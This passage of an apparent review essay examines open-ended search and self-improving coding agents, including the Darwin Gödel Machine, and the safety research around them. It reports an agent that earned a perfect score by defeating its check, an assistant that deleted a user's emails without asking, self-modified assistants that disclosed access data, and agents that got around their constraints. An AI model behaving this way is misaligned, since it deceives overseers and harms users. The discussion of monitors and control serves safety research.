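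The comparison also leaves out the training needed to build the library, as Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge. Each evolved policy trained for 20,000 episodes, so the 15 in the library used 300,000 in total, not counting policies that were discarded or not sampled. If the library saves 10,000 episodes on each new task, it would take at least 30 tasks to make up for that training. That could be worthwhile for a designer who expects many small tasks in the same environment, the use Bolouri and colleagues have in mind. They recommend ordinary training when the objective is known in advance.

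### Learnable objectives and wanted ones

If an objective passes the survival rule, then a policy can learn it in the time available and no other policy in the population does better on it, but the result may still be something nobody wants. Losing every life in Montezuma's Revenge could pass, since an agent can learn to do it faster than random play does. The cart with the hanging pole did pass, although the usual cart-pole task treats a hanging pole as failure. Either objective might be useful to somebody, but that can't be determined from the matrix.

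The rule can also discard an objective that people want. In the three-by-three example, it eliminated the reward for an ascending row. The surviving policy can still produce ascending rows, but a designer who wanted a sorting task would no longer find one among the surviving rewards.

In Eureka, F roughly represents what people want. Habitats has no equivalent during evolution, so people express what they want through the prompts at the start and the ten tasks at the end. As with an archive of robot gaits, the designer can postpone deciding what they want, but has to decide eventually. Reward programs have one advantage over most archives, which is that a person can read the code to see what each policy was trained to do. They would still need to watch the policy, because a program can differ from its description, as the spin penalty in Eureka shows.

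*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) provides stronger evidence that objectives found without a task can be useful. The system writes each skill as a short program with a success condition and a list of earlier skills to use when something is missing. To craft a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent first collects wood and stone. A language model rejects skills that look infeasible or too similar to existing ones. The system then keeps a skill only if the agent's success rate on it rises by at least five percentage points during training. In Craftax-Classic, which is based on Crafter, the researchers removed all mention of the game's 22 official achievements from the prompts. The agent's median success rate on those achievements was still 95 percent, compared with 16 percent for OMNI.

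The game probably explains part of this agreement. Its designers arranged for each tool to make the next one possible, so an agent that keeps learning whatever has just become feasible will tend to make progress that players value. In the kitchen, which has no such order, Bornemann and colleagues wrote 98 achievements by hand to define meaningful skills, and the median success rate was 67 percent. In both settings, they matched each achievement to the learned skill with the most similar name, so a human-written list determined which skills counted.

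An unwanted objective does little harm in a card game, because nobody has to use the policy. Bolouri and colleagues warn that outside controlled simulations, automatically generated objectives could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluation or reduce human oversight. They call for restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment and a reliable way to stop the system. Habitats also changes only the rewards, not the learning algorithm. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, extends the search to the agent itself.

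## The Darwin Gödel Machine and the safety objection to indirect objectives

An odd robot gait or an unwanted card-game reward does little harm, but a search that produces agents that learn and act for themselves is riskier, because the agents may pursue something that neither the designer nor the search criterion called for. Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman raise this objection in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). They wrote as insiders, since Lehman helped invent novelty search and Clune helped invent MAP-Elites. Clune also helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, which provides a concrete case to examine.

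### From the designer's aim to the agent's

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- The **ideal objective** is what the designer hopes to get from the search, such as the solution to a practical problem. It includes safety, even if the designer never mentions it.
- The **explicit incentives** are the pressures that actually drive the search, as the algorithm implements them.
- The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn.

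In directed search, the explicit incentive usually translates the ideal objective directly. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to the desired result. A researcher who hopes to create intelligence might reward simulated organisms only for surviving and reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this researcher to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't design the products.

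When the guess is wrong, the explicit incentives diverge from the ideal objective. The CoastRunners boat had the same problem, but it is harder here because the incentive is further from the hoped-for result. The agent incentives can also diverge from the explicit incentives, as when a drive that served the search criterion in one environment works against it in another. Hunger helped our ancestors to survive, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

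### Biological evolution as a case study

To show how the levels interact, Ecoffet and colleagues imagine that somebody set up biological evolution to create beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, seems unrelated to that aim, yet evolution produced humans. Humans then departed from the incentive by using birth control and caring about love, justice and creative work. A society devoted to maximising reproduction would cut much of this as inefficient. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans having transcended the incentive that shaped them.

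Training on an indirect objective conflicts with the usual approach in AI safety, which is to match an agent's incentives to the designer's and to treat departures from the training objective as a warning sign. If the training objective is only a crude means to the ideal objective, an agent that follows it faithfully may be worse than one that does not.

Ecoffet and colleagues then test this idea against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's capability and its goals are independent. In the standard illustration, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to make paperclips could understand that the goal is trivial and still turn the whole planet into paperclips. Ecoffet and colleagues think the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support and that such an agent is probably possible, even though humans have partly outgrown their inborn desires. Intelligence alone would therefore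 not lead an agent to better goals. Philosophers still disagree about moral realism, the view that ethical rules are objective facts. If it is true, the prospects might be better, because capable agents could reason their way to the same moral judgements.

The orthogonality thesis considerably weakens the lesson from evolution. Humans approve of the results of departing from evolution's incentive to reproduce, but they judge by values that the departure produced. A designer who wanted as many descendants as possible would count birth control as a failure. Departing from the explicit incentive is an improvement only if it brings the agent closer to the ideal objective, and the history of one species gives little reason to expect that in general. The thesis does not undermine the narrower point that an agent that perfectly follows a search criterion is not necessarily safe when the criterion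 was never meant to describe the goal.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a Python program built around a language model. The program contains the prompts, tools and workflow, and the agent can change all of these, but the language model itself stays fixed. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The DGM then repeats these steps:

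1. Choose parents from an archive of agents.
2. Have another language model read the record of a task that a parent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on a few coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

Step 5 is a minimal criterion, since a new agent does not have to beat its parent. The DGM also has no behaviour descriptor, so nobody had to specify which differences between agents matter. It spreads the search by favouring agents with few offspring. If a is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code, the agent's weight in step 1 is:

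weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 11% |

Agent A solves the most tasks, but the DGM is more likely to choose B because nothing has branched from B yet, and it could even choose C.

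Success is measured by the score on a fixed coding benchmark, and this formula also uses that score to guide the search. Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks in separate runs. In SWE-bench, agents must fix real problems in Python software projects, and in Polyglot they must complete exercises in several programming languages. Automated tests check the results in both.

### What the archive contributed

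After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks tried, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing specific pieces of text. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three restricted versions. The Polyglot figures in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the full system scored higher than on the whole benchmark.

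| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No open-ended exploration: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without open-ended exploration, the system made almost no progress because it could not return to an earlier agent after a bad change. On SWE-bench, always returning to the best agent recovered 16.7 of the 27 points lost, so much of the archive's value lay in making earlier agents available. Branching from weaker agents as well accounts for the other 10.3. The ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents, which fits Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones. But the DGM never abandoned its objective, since the benchmark score influenced every choice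 of parent.

Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. Zhang and colleagues evolved the SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of tasks and the first agent solved 19.0 percent. The best Polyglot agent, evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, gained little more than one percentage point with either Claude model. Some of its changes may only have compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

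### The three levels in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM's designers wanted agents that write better code, become better at improving themselves and remain safe. The explicit incentives were a benchmark score, a preference for agents with few offspring and the requirement to keep editing code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed benchmark scores reflect an agent's ability to improve itself. Some evidence supports this assumption, since 51.3 percent of the agents produced by the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the first agent made all the modifications.

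The score did not measure safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. In a separate experiment with a different score, one agent got a perfect result by defeating the check instead of improving. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped to develop the system, says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that its staff caught this easily because the archive records every change, but that preventing such behaviour needs more work.

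That failure was a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentive. The DGM provides much less evidence about agent incentives, because the language model stayed fixed and its tendencies came from earlier training. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents worked on programming tasks in isolated environments with strict time limits and had little opportunity to cause harm.

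### Sheth and colleagues on creativity and control

In a 2025 paper, revised for a machine learning conference in 2026, Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems trade control for creativity. A system without a fixed objective can find solutions that nobody could have requested, but it is also hard to steer towards valuable or safe results. Guidance that works at first may stop working as the agent and its environment change, so people have to keep updating it.

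They express part of this argument formally. Let R(A) be the harm that an observer expects from an artifact A, given everything the observer has seen up to a certain time. The artifact is acceptable if R(A) is no greater than a threshold ε. Safety certification fails if an artifact produced soon afterwards is acceptable but a later one is not:

R(earlier artifact) ≤ ε and R(later artifact) > ε

Approving one artifact therefore does not establish that its successors are safe. The formula does not show that they will be dangerous, because an artifact can be surprising and harmless. The formula also uses the same observer's estimate for both artifacts, so it describes a danger that the observer can foresee. It does not capture the more serious problem of a harmful artifact that nobody expects to be harmful.

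Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. They illustrate it with OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, and present such agents as precursors of open-ended systems. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and an audit of the collection found 512 vulnerabilities. This is an example of safety work falling behind growth, but it doesn't show that safety has to fall behind. In another of their examples, an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. That was a memory failure during a long task and had little to do with a search for novelty.

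Their proposed remedies include keeping exploration close to behaviours known to be safe and limiting how much each artifact can differ from the last. Cheap automatic monitors could screen everything and refer doubtful cases to more capable supervisors. In the revised paper, they object mainly to unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible. They accept weaker safety guarantees in art and games, and don't call for broad limits on open-ended research.

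### Keeping people able to understand and choose

Hughes and colleagues agree that open-ended systems bring serious risks, but argue that safety and usefulness often depend on the same things. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they cannot learn from it, so by Hughes and colleagues' definition it is no longer open-ended for them. Designers therefore have a practical reason to build systems that explain their results or teach their users. But output that people can learn from can still be unsafe, such as a clear explanation of how to make a dangerous chemical.

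Hughes and colleagues are less confident about steering. They call it an unsolved problem to direct an open-ended system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. They suggest having people guide the search, as Picbreeder's users did, with the system pointing out unexpected and possibly important results. They also expect some failures to be impossible to foresee, so they want safety measures that adapt and grow stronger as new risks appear. Sheth and colleagues similarly call for continually updated guidance. The two groups differ mainly on timing, since Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness research to proceed together, whereas Sheth and colleagues want the risks addressed before large-scale deployment.

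People can also leave the search alone and control what they take from it, as when a designer picks one gait from a MAP-Elites archive. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could breed the chosen agents further. People bred dogs from wolves, which had not evolved to be pets, and made foxes tame in only 30 generations. Interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone worse. Cane toads released in Australia caused widespread ecological damage and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve.

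A breeder can inspect each generation and decide which animals reproduce. Selecting agents from an archive offers similar protection, but only while the rejected agents remain contained, because escaped agents, like the toads, might be impossible to recall. A person would have time to review the 80 or so agents from a DGM run, but probably not those from a search that produces millions. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of people's preferences to help with the review, though a search could over-optimise that model, as it can any other learned reward.

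Choosing among candidates after the search is also too late if testing one causes damage. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark in which novelty search must find as many behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that hits a wall. In another proposed experiment, a controller would receive a complete statement of the ideal objective and learn which explicit incentives lead the search to it. This would let researchers measure how steerable a search is without also having to work out how to state the objective. Michael Dennis, whose thesis treats specification as lossy communication, now works on open-endedness at Google DeepMind. His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists safe and controllable open-ended systems among his current research interests.

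### When an old test score goes out of date

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most direct evidence on updated guidance. They combined the DGM's functions for choosing parents and updating the archive with another evolutionary framework, then had language models repeatedly edit a program to make it cheaper to run. The program had to carry out permitted requests and refuse all others.

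A program can save money by remembering that a user has permission and checking again only when the user's access token changes. This was safe under the original rules. After eight rounds of editing, the researchers introduced a new rule. In one version, permission also depended on a grant held elsewhere that somebody could withdraw without changing the token. Programs that relied on the remembered answer then continued to act without permission. The original program remained correct because it checked every time.

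The researchers continued 48 such searches, using either the old test scores or scores refreshed under the new rule. The table shows how many of the 48 selected programs were unsafe or fully correct after 60 edits. A fully correct program also completes all permitted work.

| | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct, main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe, independent tests | 25 | 3 |
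| Fully correct, independent tests | 6 | 43 |

All 22 failures on the main tests occurred in searches that used GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor. In each case, the archive already contained a correct program, but the unsafe one kept its place because of its old score. This supports Sheth and colleagues' warning that approval can go out of date. It also supports the case for archives, since in one recorded example, refreshing the scores brought back a correct program before the editor wrote any new code.

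Testing the program that was running mattered most. In a related experiment with 72 searches, applying the new tests only to the parents left 22 unsafe programs in use. Applying them only to the program chosen to run left none that were unsafe on the main tests and two that were unsafe on the independent ones. Rejecting bad proposals was not always enough. In 14 of 84 trials under unchanged rules, the current program and both proposed replacements failed, so keeping the current program left the failure in place. Restoring the original program ended the failure every time.

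Self-improvement still brought benefits with these safeguards in place. In the study's main set of trials, programs that had to pass the full tests ended up fully correct and still cut running costs by more than 43 percent on average. That figure leaves out the cost of testing, so it does not settle whether a trade-off with speed is necessary. The researchers also knew that the rule had changed and supplied the new tests, whereas in ordinary use somebody would first have to notice the change.

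### Changes that help in one task and harm in another

Agents can also become less safe without any change in the rules. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. Each assistant practised on ordinary tasks before facing safety tests. In one example, a change that had helped in an earlier task led the assistant to disclose access information that the recipient did not need. An otherwise identical assistant that could not modify itself withheld the information.

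The self-modifying assistants completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but they had safety failures in every comparison. These results show that harmless-looking feedback can cause later failures without any attacker, but not how often this happens, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the self-modifying assistant failed and the unmodified one stayed safe. The researchers also found signs of the problem in the assistants' written reasoning, and a monitor based on these signs reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

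Some other work from 2026 supports the safety objection, and some weakens it. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that safety rules gradually lose their influence in closed groups of agents that receive no outside feedback, because the agents' growing conversation crowds the rules out. *SAHOO* (2026) reports steady quality gains on three types of benchmark task while monitoring for drift and enforcing fixed constraints. Its constraints were simple pass-or-fail conditions, which suit properties that somebody can already state and check. When Sakana AI announced a new laboratory for self-improving systems in 2026, it listed failures it had seen over two years, including changes that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment and agents that find ways around their constraints. It calls these the central engineering problem of such systems.

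### How much the agents may change

In the DGM, the agents could not edit the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly to save computing power, and they suggest letting future agents change the exploration process too. Some later systems keep the search outside the agent but guide it differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, judges an agent partly by the promise of its whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

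This could speed up improvement, but it also gives agents more influence over the process meant to constrain them. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of the system beyond the agents' reach, where it can evaluate and stop the rest. The designer would still have to specify what that part checks for, and somebody would have to update it when conditions change.
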